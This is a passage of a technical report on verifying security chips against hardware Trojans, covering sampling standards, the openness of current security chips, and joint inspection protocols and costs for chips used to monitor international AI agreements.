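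The standard also tolerates some failures. *Sampling Plan*, a worked example of ISO 2859, describes a production run of 4,000 units in which an inspector tests 200 and accepts the lot if no more than ten fail. If 4% of the chips, or 160, had a backdoor, the lot would usually pass. Tolerating a few accidental defects keeps production cheap, but even one confirmed case of sabotage is an emergency. The standard's 1999 edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes*, states its purpose as inducing suppliers to maintain quality through the "economic and psychological pressure" of rejected lots. That pressure works on a firm that wants to sell chips, but it matters less to one whose government has told it to plant a backdoor.

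A companion standard for isolated lots, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), is a better starting point. It doesn't depend on a supplier's past record, and buyers choose a plan by the worst quality they are willing to risk accepting. A lot of that quality usually has a less than 10% chance of being accepted, which is a weaker standard than the 5% used here. A buyer would also have to choose a plan that allows no failures. *LTPD* reproduces such plans from older US military standards. For 90% confidence, they require testing 45 chips to rule out a 5% defect rate, 231 for 1% and 461 for 0.5%.

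SAE AS6171, a standard for detecting counterfeit electronic parts, sounds closer to the problem. According to SAE International's *Test Methods Standard; General Requirements, Suspect/Counterfeit, Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical Parts* (2016), it applies when a buyer decides to use parts from a broker or with an unknown history. It allows no suspect parts in the sample. PJLabs' *AS6171 Working Document* (2023), a checklist for people who accredit laboratories, explains that a laboratory must stop testing the lot if it finds a suspect part, although the customer may ask it to continue. The standard has separate sampling plans for lots of up to 200 parts and for larger lots.

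These rules are sensible, but their accompanying tests look for old, relabelled or copied parts. Azarian (2022), in *SAE AS6171*, counts 69 signs of counterfeiting on the standard's list, including damaged contacts, traces of an earlier label and missing bond wires. A Trojan that the foundry built into a genuine chip may show none of them. Under PJLabs' checklist, a laboratory with neither an authentic part nor suitable specifications can judge parts by their consistency with the rest of the lot, but this comparison would not expose an altered mask used for every chip in the lot. The usual target for moderate risk is only 65% confidence of detection.

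Azarian, who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, acknowledged that the edition then in force didn't address tampered parts. The committee has since worked on a method called netlist assurance, in which a laboratory recovers the netlist from a physical chip and looks for hidden circuits and departures from the expected design. Das (2026), in *CALCE/SMTA Counterfeit Symposium in its Twentieth Year*, reports that the ballot on this method closed with no disapprovals and that SAE planned to cover tampering in its next release. As of April 2026, the edition in force still dated from 2018. A buyer who writes that edition into a contract can use its rule of accepting no suspect parts, but must specify the layout comparison separately.

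## How far can today's open security chips be checked?

A buyer can compare a chip with its layout only if the layout is available. Cross's *The State of Open Silicon* lists four things that an open chip project can publish, which are the manuals, the source, the tools that build the chip and the GDSII layout. Most current projects stop at the source. OpenTitan, Caliptra, TROPIC01 and Baochip-1x all publish the code for most or all of their digital logic, but none offers the public a complete layout. HEP, a German research chip, comes much closer, but it isn't a finished product.

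### OpenTitan and Caliptra

OpenTitan is a root of trust, the component that checks the first software a computer runs. All later checks depend on it. The British non-profit lowRISC maintains the design, and Nuvoton produces the first chip. Google announced in March that the chip was shipping in Chromebooks and would reach Google's data centres later in the year (*OpenTitan shipping in production*, 2026). The announcement doesn't give the manufacturing process.

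The published source doesn't cover the whole chip. According to lowRISC's *OpenTitan*, building the chip also requires analog circuits, memories and power circuits, which belong to chip vendors and foundries and are usually closed. OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification* describes how the main analog block connects to the rest of the chip. That block contains the clocks, the voltage regulators, the sensors that detect physical attacks and the random number generator. Leaving the random number generator closed is a concern because Becker and colleagues aimed their doping Trojan at one.

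The licence also allows companies to modify the design and manufacture it without publishing their changes, as OpenTitan's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain. The public source may therefore differ from what a particular company built. An outsider can produce a layout from that source, and OpenROAD lists an OpenTitan layout for a 12-nanometre GlobalFoundries process among its projects. But that layout would differ from the one Nuvoton used, so it can't serve as the golden layout for the chip in a Chromebook. The chips also aren't sold on the open market, according to lowRISC, so an inspector would probably have to buy a Chromebook and take it apart to get a sample.

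One outside laboratory, Fraunhofer AISEC, has opened the production chip. Its *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes how researchers exposed the die by etching and milling, located its critical parts by the faint light they emit, and tried to extract keys or disrupt the chip with lasers. Others can repeat the attacks because the test software is open. The evaluation provides valuable evidence about how well the chip resists attack, but it doesn't test whether the chip matches its published design.

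Caliptra is a root of trust that companies build into their own data-centre chips. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* describes it as a self-contained island with its own processor core, read-only memory and encryption circuits. Every company starts from the same source, so one audit can serve them all. But each company has to lay the block out for its own chip and manufacturing process, so inspectors would need a new golden layout for every product. That layout would be part of a larger one that belongs to the company.

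Inspectors could photograph only the Caliptra block inside the processor, but they would learn nothing about the circuits around it. In one of the two ways to deploy Caliptra, the host chip's startup code still controls the order in which firmware loads. Confirming that the block matches its layout would not check that code.

### TROPIC01

TROPIC01 stores keys and signs data for devices such as cryptocurrency wallets. The company Tropic Square has sold it since February 2025, according to *Tropic Square launches industry's first open secure element* (West, 2025). Unlike the OpenTitan chip, it is easy to get. Tropic Square's *Resource library* offers a small board with the chip soldered on for €9.50, and links to the chip's full hardware source and firmware. The library lists no netlist, layout or factory test patterns.

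The closed parts are the standard cells, the power supplies, the memories, the random number generator and a circuit that derives a unique identity from tiny variations in the silicon. Tropic Square's *FAQs* explain that the company licenses many of these from others because no open versions exist. Outside partners also do the placement and routing, and the Taiwanese foundry UMC makes the chip. The company argues that open source code lets outsiders check its design for backdoors, but concedes that it is harder to prove nobody inserted one during manufacturing.

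Tropic Square will also change the startup code in the chip's masks for a customer, or sell the chip without its logo. These are ordinary services, but two genuine TROPIC01 chips could therefore be made from different masks, and the label may not show which version is inside. Even an inspector with a golden layout would have to know which version it describes.

### The HEP chip

The HEP researchers wanted to build a security chip with open tools from source to layout, and sent three versions to the German institute IHP in 2023. Henkes, Reith and colleagues explain in *Evaluating an open-source hardware approach from HDL to GDS* that no open European PDK existed when they began, so they used IHP's proprietary one for the first two versions. Both produced working chips, according to OpenROAD's *Driving an open-source based vision for a resilient supply chain*. The third version used the same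 source code as the second, but with an open PDK.

An outsider could check only that third version. HEP Alliance's *hsm* gives the build instructions, which are to copy one folder into OpenROAD's scripts and run them, and points to the build sent to the factory in December 2023. An inspector could start from that published build, or rebuild the layout and compare the two.

Some gaps remain. For the earlier versions, the researchers needed commercial programs to insert the scan chain and run the final layout checks, and IHP added the fill metal with its own tools. Memory takes up three-quarters of the second chip's 13.7 square millimetres, and an open program for generating memory blocks was still planned when Henkes and colleagues wrote their paper.

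The logic, meaning everything except the memory, occupies about 3.5 square millimetres, which is small enough to photograph with an electron microscope. The blind test on four chips took 12 to 50 hours per square millimetre, so at that rate the work would take two to seven days. It would probably take less, because 130-nanometre cells are larger and need less magnification. The logic would be a good first subject for a comparison that anyone could repeat from public files.

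Anyone who compared HEP with its published design would not yet be checking a useful security chip. HEP runs at 25 megahertz and has neither permanent memory nor a trustworthy random number generator, because the researchers found no suitable open components. Without permanent memory, it can't keep a key when the power goes off. A successor project plans to put security circuits based on Caliptra into the same open process. The German science news service idw reported that the first opportunities to manufacture them should come by mid-2026.

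### Baochip-1x

An ordinary buyer can check Baochip-1x more thoroughly than any other chip in this group. TSMC makes it in a 22-nanometre process, and it has a 350-megahertz processor, 2 megabytes of working memory, 4 megabytes of permanent memory and the usual defences of a security chip. The first boards left the factory on 26 June 2026 (bunnie, 2026, *Dabao Boards Are En Route & New BIO Tools!*). The chip also powered the electronic badge of that year's DEF CON hacker conference (Vedhathiri, *DEFCON 34's Badge Had a Hackable Open-Source Chip*).

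bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x* draws the line between open and closed by what a circuit does to data. The source for the processor cores and encryption circuits is public. The closed parts include the internal bus that carries data between blocks, the electrical side of the USB connection, the clock generator, the voltage regulators and the input and output pads. Huang calls these parts "wires", because whatever goes in at one end should come out unchanged at the other.

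This is a sensible way to decide what to open first, but the bus is an exception. Keys may well travel over it, so a backdoor there could copy them without altering anything in transit. Huang admits nobody can rule this out, though users can test the bus from outside over a wide range of conditions. In an earlier bunniestudios post about a 22-nanometre chip from the startup Cramium, apparently the forerunner of Baochip-1x, he called a closed bus the biggest red flag in the project. Cramium wanted a proven bus design because a fault in the bus could ruin the whole chip.

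The die also contains a closed processor. Huang could afford to make the chip only because another company, Crossbar, was already making one and let him add his processor cores in unused space. Crossbar's version runs on a proprietary Arm core. Crowd Supply explains that both products use the same masks and that the factory permanently switches off Crossbar's features on chips sold as Baochip-1x. The statement that everything able to compute on data is open to inspection therefore applies only to the logic that is switched on.

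An infrared image can show that the Arm core is there, but it probably can't show that the core is off. A reader of the Cramium post asked how users could be sure that nobody would revive this "zombie core", and suggested connecting part of it to a separate pin so that users could test it. Huang's replies there don't address this.

Access to the source code has already let one reader spot a possible weakness in the design. Crossbar's AES circuit seemed to use an old way of masking its power consumption, which researchers had shown to be insecure by 2005. Huang, who hadn't designed or reviewed that circuit, agreed that the weakness was quite possible. He had built a separate AES implementation for his own processor, with a different defence.

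Owners can also use the source code to test the chip. Huang's tools simulate the chip's input and output processor from the code used to make it, so an owner can run the same program on the chip and in simulation and compare the results. The Cramium post suggests testing other blocks the same way, using random data. It also proposes speeding up a block until it fails and comparing that speed with the speed predicted from the source code, which is a simple form of the delay test described earlier.

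The package allows infrared inspection, which can confirm that the large blocks are in the right places and that there are no hidden kilobytes of memory. bunniestudios offers full-chip images from several instruments for download, so buyers can compare their own pictures with reference images, though not with a golden layout.

Buyers also need to know which revision they have. Most of the first boards carry revision A0. The later A1 contains fixes for Crossbar's product and tighter control over the settings of the permanent memory. Someone who compares an A0 chip with an image of an A1 may find a difference that was not caused by tampering.

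A Hacker News user asked how to know that a Baochip-1x is what it's sold as. Huang, posting as bunnie (2026), replied that infrared inspection isn't perfect but is the best he can offer until more PDKs are open. TSMC's PDK is confidential, so he can't publish the layout or the drawings of the cells. Buyers can check the number of memory blocks against the source, but they can't look up which cell belongs at a given spot. An open PDK would let them do that, though they would still have to check the wiring by other means.

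### What each maker publishes

In the table, "not listed" means the makers' documents don't mention an item, though it may be available elsewhere. Those documents don't describe comparing the silicon with a complete layout for any of the five designs.

| | OpenTitan | Caliptra | TROPIC01 | HEP, third version | Baochip-1x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | digital logic | digital logic | digital logic | digital logic | most digital logic, but not the bus |
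| Netlist and layout | not listed | differ for every host chip | not listed | factory build published | withheld |
| Cell library | not listed | depends on the host chip | closed | open | closed |
| Factory test patterns | not listed | not listed | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| Process | not stated | that of the host chip | UMC, size not stated | IHP, 130 nm | TSMC, 22 nm |
| Status in late 2026 | in several Google products | block for data-centre chips | on sale | research chip, successor planned | first boards shipped in June |
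| Complete golden layout for a stranger? | no | no | no | probably, apart from fill | no |
| Reported checks of the silicon | attack tests | not listed | outside security evaluations | working chips from the first two versions | memory blocks counted against the source |

For OpenTitan, Caliptra and TROPIC01, "open" therefore covers the source code of the digital logic and little of the physical chip. The same is true of Baochip-1x, except that its package lets buyers see some of the silicon.

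### Older open processes and newer closed ones

HEP is easier to check than Baochip-1x largely because of where its designers had it made. OpenROAD supports the three foundries' open kits for 130 and 180 nanometres, as well as two open academic kits that no factory uses. Users have to get their own access to newer processes, such as TSMC's 65-nanometre and Intel's 22-nanometre ones. An older process also makes inspection easier because its shapes are larger.

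The price of the masks favours older processes too. Huang puts a set at 22 nanometres in the single-digit millions of dollars, and a whole chip project at tens of millions, including staff and design tools. For Cramium's chip, he expected more than $20 million. A reader of that post countered that a full set for 180 nanometres costs less than $90,000. These are informal figures from people in the trade, but the gap is too wide for the exact numbers to matter much.

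The advantage of a newer process is in the cost of each chip. Huang considers 22 and 28 nanometres the cheapest processes per transistor, if a company can afford the masks. Memory shows the difference well. HEP's 256 kilobytes take up 10.2 square millimetres. At that density, the 2 megabytes of working memory in Baochip-1x would need

8 × 10.2 ≈ 82 square millimetres,

about five times the area of an entire 22-nanometre chip measuring 4 millimetres on a side, which is the size of one that Huang shows. He also argues that older processes are too slow for some newer kinds of cryptography, and that their limited memory would force designers to add a second chip. An attacker could then listen to the connection between the two.

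His critic replied that the memory limit came from a free manufacturing programme that allowed each design only about 10 square millimetres. A designer who buys a whole mask set can use up to 858 square millimetres, or 83 times as much. Huang agreed that this was technically possible, but compared two hypothetical chips. The first is a very large chip made in an old process, which sells for $200 and can be verified down to its transistors. The second is a small chip made in a new process, which sells for $5 and can be audited only down to its source. He expects almost every customer to choose the $5 chip.

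That is probably right for a mass market, but it is less clear for a small order. Take $5 and $200 as the cost of making each chip, and assume that masks cost $5 million for the newer process and $90,000 for the older one. The older process then saves $4.91 million at the start and costs $195 more per chip, so it is cheaper for orders of up to

$4,910,000 ÷ $195 ≈ 25,000 chips.

The newer process probably also needs more engineering, which would raise this number. A simpler design would raise it too, because a chip that only has to hold a few keys and sign messages doesn't need 2 megabytes of memory. An organisation that wants several thousand chips it can really check has good reason to choose an old, open process. Baochip-1x was affordable because another company had paid for the masks, and the organisation couldn't count on the same opportunity.

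Huang doesn't dispute that a fully open chip would be better, but he estimates that it could take more than a decade before anyone can make commercially competitive chips of this kind with fully open technology. In the meantime, he wants programmers to write software for open processors, so that there are already users for better chips when they arrive.

### Why makers withhold their layouts

The most immediate reason is the nondisclosure agreement that comes with most PDKs. SkyWater, GlobalFoundries and IHP have opened their kits, which shows that the secrecy isn't technically necessary. *Google/SkyWater and the Promise of the Open PDK* attributes part of the secrecy to the small number of companies that sell commercial design tools. Foundries have to support each tool's formats, so they have an incentive to support as few tools as possible, which keeps the same companies dominant.

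Makers also worry about copying. Tropic Square says a foundry could not make a TROPIC01 from its published files alone. Huang adds that many chip startups hope to be bought, and a buyer will pay less for a design that is already free. Google, by contrast, uses security chips in its own products and benefits if several suppliers can make them. OpenTitan's licence lets anyone manufacture the design, but the companies that do so still depend on closed blocks from other suppliers. Even a maker that doesn't fear copying may therefore be unable to release the full layout.

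Certification can also discourage openness. Banks and governments often require a certificate under a standard such as Common Criteria. As Huang understands the scoring, a flaw counts as more serious if public source code makes it easier to find, so an open chip can score worse than a closed one with the same flaw. Such a rule rewards secrecy even where an audit would have removed the flaw. Open chips may still be able to get certified, since lowRISC says that OpenTitan's designers built it to meet Common Criteria requirements.

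Huang accepts that secrecy makes sense for military equipment, where a delay of a few days can matter, the owner controls who gets the hardware, and destroying a secret is better than losing it. Bank cards and phones are different because the manufacturer hands them to millions of people, including potential attackers, who have years to study them. He also points out that a chipmaker can lose tens of millions of dollars if someone finds a flaw that an update can't repair. The company therefore has a strong reason to keep its design private, but this secrecy doesn't help customers whose keys are at risk.

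Tropic Square's most specific reason for not publishing its full layout is to hide the positions of its laser and electromagnetic detectors, so that attackers don't know where to aim. A well-equipped attacker could open a few chips and look for the detectors, so secrecy mostly delays attacks, which is what many such defences are meant to do. The company could publish a layout without the detectors, but inspectors would then find unexplained circuits in the blank areas and couldn't tell a detector from a Trojan unless someone they trusted had seen the complete file.

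## How could two distrustful parties run the check together?

If rival states agreed to limit AI, each would want evidence that the other was complying, and much of it could come from chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes AI processors that log their activity, and separate monitoring devices that record the data passing between processors. Both states have to trust the chips that keep these records. The state that owns the data centre needs to know that the chips won't spy on its computers or sabotage them, and the other state needs to know that the records are accurate.

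A monitoring chip is much easier to check than an AI processor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) notes that a monitor could be easier to make because its workload is less demanding. It could also be small and use an older manufacturing process, which would make it possible to inspect with the microscope methods that researchers have tested.

### What the proposals ask of inspectors

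*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that inspectors delayer and scan a random sample of chips to verify their circuits, oversee manufacturing, or do both. It calls all of these options technically ambitious. It suggests that the host state scan monitoring devices, "with more intensive tear-downs for a random sample". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors check "a small number of randomly selected fabricated chips". Such a check would expose a changed mask, but probably not a change to only a few chips.

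*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as currently deployable, but it also cites an auditing framework by Brundage and colleagues. The framework's highest level includes destroying hardware samples, and Brundage and colleagues consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* is more pessimistic and classes any chip that a state didn't make and assemble at home as "always untrusted, even if inspected". *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the forum version of the same working paper, cites doping Trojans and three decades of failed attempts in nuclear arms control.

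This is a strong objection if inspection has to prove that a chip is clean. But the working paper also assumes that a state will cheat only if it expects to stay hidden. Such a state gives up when the chance of being caught, multiplied by the loss it would suffer, exceeds the expected gain, so an imperfect inspection can be worthwhile. If the state alters ten of 1,000 chips and inspectors open 57, they have a 45% chance of picking at least one altered chip. Assuming they recognise it, the loss from being caught has to be a little over twice the expected gain to deter the state. If the state alters only one chip, the chance is about 6%, and the loss has to be about 18 times the gain.

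### A joint procedure

Suppose two states, X and Y, have ordered 1,000 identical monitoring chips. Each chip has about one square millimetre of logic, like the 28-nanometre chip in the blind test. Neither state trusts the other, and either may have influence over the foundry. The procedure below combines methods from earlier sections with ideas from the proposals, and nobody appears to have tried it as a whole.

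Before the foundry makes any masks, each state rebuilds the layout from the published source. If the two files differ, the states check that both implement the source and choose one. They sign its hash, and the foundry confirms that it received the same file. This exposes anyone who alters the file on its way to the foundry, as well as a corrupt design tool that only one state uses. It also prevents either state from later producing a different "original" to explain away a mismatch found in the chip. Engineers from both states will need access to the foundry's confidential design kit, including its cell drawings. The signed hash does not prevent the foundry from making altered masks.

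When the chips arrive, the states have to choose samples so that neither can influence the choice. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a coin-flip protocol that would work here. Each state picks a long random number and sends the other a commitment, such as a hash, which fixes the number without revealing it. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit with XOR. If X picked 1011 and Y picked 0110, the result is 1101. It is random as long as at least one state chose randomly. A state that sees the other's number and then refuses to reveal its own should forfeit, because otherwise it could back out of any draw it disliked.

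The result determines a random order for all 1,000 serial numbers, so the foundry can't predict which chips will be sampled, and neither state can steer the other towards unaltered ones. The first 57 chips go to X and the next 57 to Y. Each state needs its own full sample because it can't rely on the other's laboratory. If 50 of the 1,000 chips are altered, each state has a 95% chance of getting at least one of them. Representatives of both states then take an infrared image of each sampled chip, run a scan test on it and seal it for the journey.

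Each laboratory opens its chips from the back, photographs the cells and compares them with the signed layout. It also delayers at least one chip from the front to check the wiring. Before discussing their findings, the laboratories exchange hashes of their image files, so neither can later edit an image to support an accusation or hide a discovery. The imaging should catch a foundry that altered a mask used for every chip, and will probably catch one that altered 50 chips or more. It can miss look-alike cells and changes in doping, though the scan test may expose some of them.

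The other 886 chips stay under a joint seal. Once the laboratories clear the samples, both states photograph every remaining chip in infrared and compare the images with those taken of the samples before they were destroyed. According to bunniestudios, this level of inspection is enough to deter most counterfeits and substitutions. But a change too small to show in infrared could pass the whole procedure if it affects fewer than 50 chips.

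A second random draw makes such a change less useful. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes, proposes assigning the remaining chips to buyers at random. If X and Y do this, an attacker who has altered one of the 886 chips can't aim it at a particular machine. The notes also suggest letting whistleblowers put down a deposit to name chips for analysis, which could help where random sampling is weakest.

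### Settling disagreements

The laboratories will raise many false alarms. The blind test produced 360 for the 28-nanometre chip, and at that rate each state would get about 20,500 flagged cells from 57 chips. Even if reviewers clear all but one in 1,000, X and Y will have about 41 unexplained cells between them.

The working paper warns that a check stops deterring if a cheat can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction. But if the inspecting state treats every malfunction as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. The parties should therefore test the system beforehand to learn what typically causes false alarms, and agree on how they will investigate each anomaly and attribute it to error or malice.

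For microscope images, the investigation could start with cleaning the cell and photographing it again. Opening a chip from the back leaves the cells in place, so experts from the other state can examine the same spot with their own instrument, as well as the same position on other chips. If the foundry changed a mask used for the whole delivery, each state can find the change in its own samples without having to trust the other.

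Disputes over changes to a single chip are much harder to settle, because only one state holds the evidence. X could alter its own sample with an ion beam and then accuse Y. The workshop participants recognised the problem of false claims about destroyed chips but didn't finish a protocol. They also pointed out that it may no longer be possible to confirm a half-destroyed chip's identity electronically. One of their suggestions was to do the analysis in public, as in some vote recounts. X and Y could each send a witness to the other's laboratory to stay with every chip from when its seal is broken until its images are complete. When a laboratory delayers a chip from the front, both states should photograph each layer before anyone removes it.

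With witnesses, X and Y could also trust the results from all 114 chips, which would raise their chance of picking at least one of ten altered chips from 45% to 70%.

The workshop notes also propose mixing deliberately altered chips into the batch to see whether inspectors find them. This requires the manufacturer's help, which could give an attacker another opportunity. In the blind test, Moos altered the layout files instead. X and Y can't test each other that way because each has the signed file and could compare it with the altered one. Each state can still test its own analysts, as long as they see only the altered file.

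Differences between the laboratories also cause problems. If X has better microscopes, it may find changes that Y can't confirm. Opening more chips won't help Y if its microscope can't show the altered feature. X could also build a copy of Y's laboratory and try altered chips there until one passes. The working paper raises the same concern about attackers who rehearse in secret on replicas.

Y's best protection is probably to insist on an older manufacturing process, which makes shapes large enough for both laboratories to inspect. Y could also send some of its chips to a neutral verification authority, as Ilhan and colleagues recommend. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests publishing some details of a verification system and keeping others confidential. Y could likewise agree on the main inspection openly but keep a few extra tests secret, since X can't prepare for a test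 it doesn't know about.

### What the procedure would cost

Universities rent out focused ion beams for $100 to $350 an hour, and one charges $165 an hour for its staff to do the work. The budget below assumes that an electron microscope costs $200 an hour and can run unattended, and that all skilled labour costs $165 an hour. Its figures for microscope time and the number of flagged cells come from Puschner and colleagues' 28-nanometre chip.

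| Item | Amount of work | Cost for both states |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing chips | 114 chips, 8 hours each (assumed) | $150,000 |
| Microscope | 114 chips, 36 hours each (measured) | $821,000 |
| Reviewing flagged cells | 360 per chip (measured), one minute each (assumed) | $113,000 |
| Infrared screening | 886 chips, half an hour on each state's machine (assumed) | $146,000 |
| Infrared machines | two, at about $6,000 each (Huang's estimate, converted) | $12,000 |
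| Total | | $1.24 million |

That is about $1,400 for each chip left to use. The total excludes rebuilding the layout, the scan tests, travel, witnesses, guards and the full inspection of the wiring. It is also based on both states being able to rent suitable laboratories, since buying the equipment could cost millions. The destroyed chips add little to the cost, since all 114 chips would cost $570 at $5 each.

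Changing one assumption at a time gives these totals:

| Changed assumption | Total |
|---|---|
| Detect only changes in masks, with five chips per state | $0.27 million |
| Detect 100 altered chips instead of 50 | $0.72 million |
| Microscope at $100 an hour | $0.83 million |
| Microscope at $350 an hour | $1.86 million |
| Add one month of microscope time per state for wiring | $1.53 million |
| Inspectors overlook half of the altered chips they open | $2.33 million |
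| Five square millimetres of logic instead of one | $5.0 million |
| Detect ten altered chips instead of 50 | $5.0 million |
| Detect one altered chip | impossible |

The cost depends most on the smallest number of altered chips that the states want to detect. Reducing that number from 50 to ten quadruples the cost, as does making the logic five times larger. Detecting a single altered chip is impossible because each state would need its own sample of 950 chips. The states could save a great deal of money by designing a monitoring system that still works if a few of its chips are bad.

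The two laboratories can work at the same time, so with one microscope each they need 86 days for the cells. Delayering is slower, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests several ways to speed it up. A laboratory could expose a different layer on each of many copies of the chip and scan them all at once, or use an instrument with many electron beams. Machines that write masks already have up to 260,000 beams. The inspectors could also scan only the security-critical part of a chip.

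Exposing one layer per copy works for detecting a changed mask, because every copy has the change. It is much weaker when only some chips are altered, because the laboratory may photograph only the metal wiring of an altered chip and miss the changed cells several layers below.

### Custody after the inspection

The chips also need protection on their way to the data centre. According to bunniestudios, most anti-tamper tape can be bought by the roll on grey markets. Seals with a random pattern, such as glitter, are harder to copy, but few people use them and the tools for checking them aren't standardised.

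*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* suggests recording each stage of a chip's manufacture on a public blockchain. A secret key, derived for example from tiny variations in the silicon, would identify the chip. This could reveal whether the chip was later swapped, but a chip that the foundry altered from the start would still have a valid identity.

Once the chips are installed, they are in the host state's own building. According to the working paper, seals and electronic identities are unlikely to provide full protection against a highly capable state in the near future, so it assumes cameras, sensors or guards of diverse backgrounds. Host-country representatives have long accompanied nuclear inspectors, which reassures the host that the inspectors aren't spying or tampering.

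X and Y could also keep sampling. The forum version of the working paper recommends that inspectors be able to remove optical parts at a moment's notice and take them to a laboratory. Inspectors can do the same with the monitoring chips if they sit in sockets. If 50 of the 886 chips were altered, a state would have to open 51 to have a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip, which would cost about $485,000 on the assumptions above. Infrared imaging is much cheaper to repeat and doesn't use up the chips, as long as the device leaves their backs accessible.

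### Systems that need less inspection

Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that doesn't require a chip both states trust. It sits on the network links between a data centre and the outside world. The verifying state's hardware computes hashes of the traffic, and that state can later demand the original data behind any hash for a confidential check. A passive optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre, gives the host state a copy of every hash the hardware sends out. The host recomputes the hashes and confirms that the hardware sends nothing else.

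Each state then relies on its own processors and on optical parts that contain no logic and that both states can inspect. But each state still needs good evidence about its own chips, and guards must make sure there is no other connection. The gateway has not yet been tested in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues also calculate that small variations in AI outputs could hide up to 40 megabits of data per second in a cluster of 200,000 processors. In that worst case, someone could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

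#### A processor older than the agreement

Another approach is to use a chip made before anyone had a reason to sabotage it. Kütt and Glaser built a device around the 6502, a processor from the 1970s (*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, 2019). It measures gamma radiation and displays only a pass or a fail, so inspectors would use it to confirm that an object is a genuine warhead without learning its secret design. The host has to know that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector has to know that the host can't rig the result.

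Kütt and Glaser give two reasons to trust a chip as old as the 6502. Its limited computing power makes a useful backdoor hard to implement. It is also implausible that someone planted a suitable flaw more than 40 years ago, for a device nobody had yet designed, and that it has stayed hidden since. The 6502 has only 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have reconstructed its complete circuit from photographs.

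The prototype uses an Apple IIe computer with two added circuit boards. It sorts 262,144 radiation pulses by energy, which takes two to three minutes, and combines them into 12 groups. It then compares the count in each group, Mᵢ, with the count from a known genuine object, Tᵢ:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² ÷ Tᵢ.

If a group has 120 pulses where the genuine object had 100, it adds 20² ÷ 100 = 4 to the total. A large total means the objects differ. Kütt and Glaser tested this with a cobalt source as the genuine object and the same source plus a little caesium as the fake. They measured each object 150 times, and the totals for the two were clearly separate.

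The experiment shows that the old processor is powerful enough for this job, but not that a particular chip is an old 6502. Someone could put a modern chip into an old package, and factories still make the 6502, so not every copy can be trusted because of its age. Kütt and Glaser planned to look into X-ray microscopy and ways to confirm a chip's age. The two added boards also contain newer parts that need checking.

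Old processors are far too slow for most monitoring of AI. A single 100-gigabit network link can carry millions of packets a second, while the 6502 runs at about one million clock cycles a second, so it would have less than one cycle for each packet.

#### Chips that the buyer configures

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) contains a grid of small logic blocks and switchable connections. The buyer loads a file that turns them into a particular circuit, so the manufacturer doesn't know in advance which blocks will handle a secret key. If the manufacturer has tampered with ten of 10,000 blocks, and the buyer spreads a sensitive circuit over 100 blocks chosen at random, the chance that the circuit uses a tampered block is about 10%. Even if it does, that block may not be in a position to do anything useful to the manufacturer.

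FPGAs are already used for sensitive work. Huang keeps his passwords on Precursor, an open device built around one, and the forum version of the working paper mentions FPGAs from specially protected supply chains in air-defence networks. But Huang finds FPGAs expensive, so he wants to replace Precursor's with a cheaper dedicated chip that users can inspect.

Random placement protects only the part of the chip that the buyer configures. The pins, the clock circuits and the circuit that loads the configuration are in fixed positions. A backdoor in the loading circuit could read or change the whole design, wherever the buyer has put the key. The manufacturer could also make the same change to every logic block. Inspectors would still need to examine the fixed circuits and a sample of the blocks, and FPGA makers generally don't publish the layouts needed for this.

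#### Checking results instead of the chip

Some results are much easier to check than to compute. Suppose a fast, untrusted chip multiplies two tables of numbers, P and Q, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and returns the product R. Doing this directly takes a billion multiplications. A slow, trusted chip can instead pick a random column v of zeros and ones after it receives R, then test whether

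P × (Q × v) = R × v.

Each test takes at most three million multiplications, so 20 tests take at most 60 million, about a seventeenth of the original work. If R is wrong, each test exposes the error at least half the time, so the chance that all 20 miss it is less than one in a million.

*Verifiable ASICs* (2016), by Wahby, Howald and colleagues, divides the work between two chips. A fast chip from an untrusted foundry produces each result and a mathematical proof that it is correct, and a slower chip from a trusted foundry checks the proof. Inspectors can then concentrate on the slower chip. The checker can have less computing power than the original work requires, according to *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of such methods.

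However, producing a general-purpose proof usually takes far more computing than the task itself. Engineers design special processors for it, such as the one in *zkPHIRE* (2025). The forum version of the working paper cites a method that needs about 803 seconds on a graphics processor to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. Proving only a random sample of runs makes this practical. In a data centre with 200,000 graphics processors, 100 of them could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If they all pass, the verifying state can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the runs broke the rules.

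The working paper also describes a way to avoid proofs. A small trusted device gives the inputs to an untrusted AI processor but withholds the result that the host state claims, so a corrupt processor can't simply copy it. The processor repeats the computation, and the trusted device compares the new result with the claimed one.

Both methods can show that a result is correct, but neither shows that a chip doesn't leak secrets. A security chip could sign every message correctly and still leak its key by radio or through small variations in timing. So checking results can replace much of the inspection of a processor that only computes, but not of a chip that holds keys.
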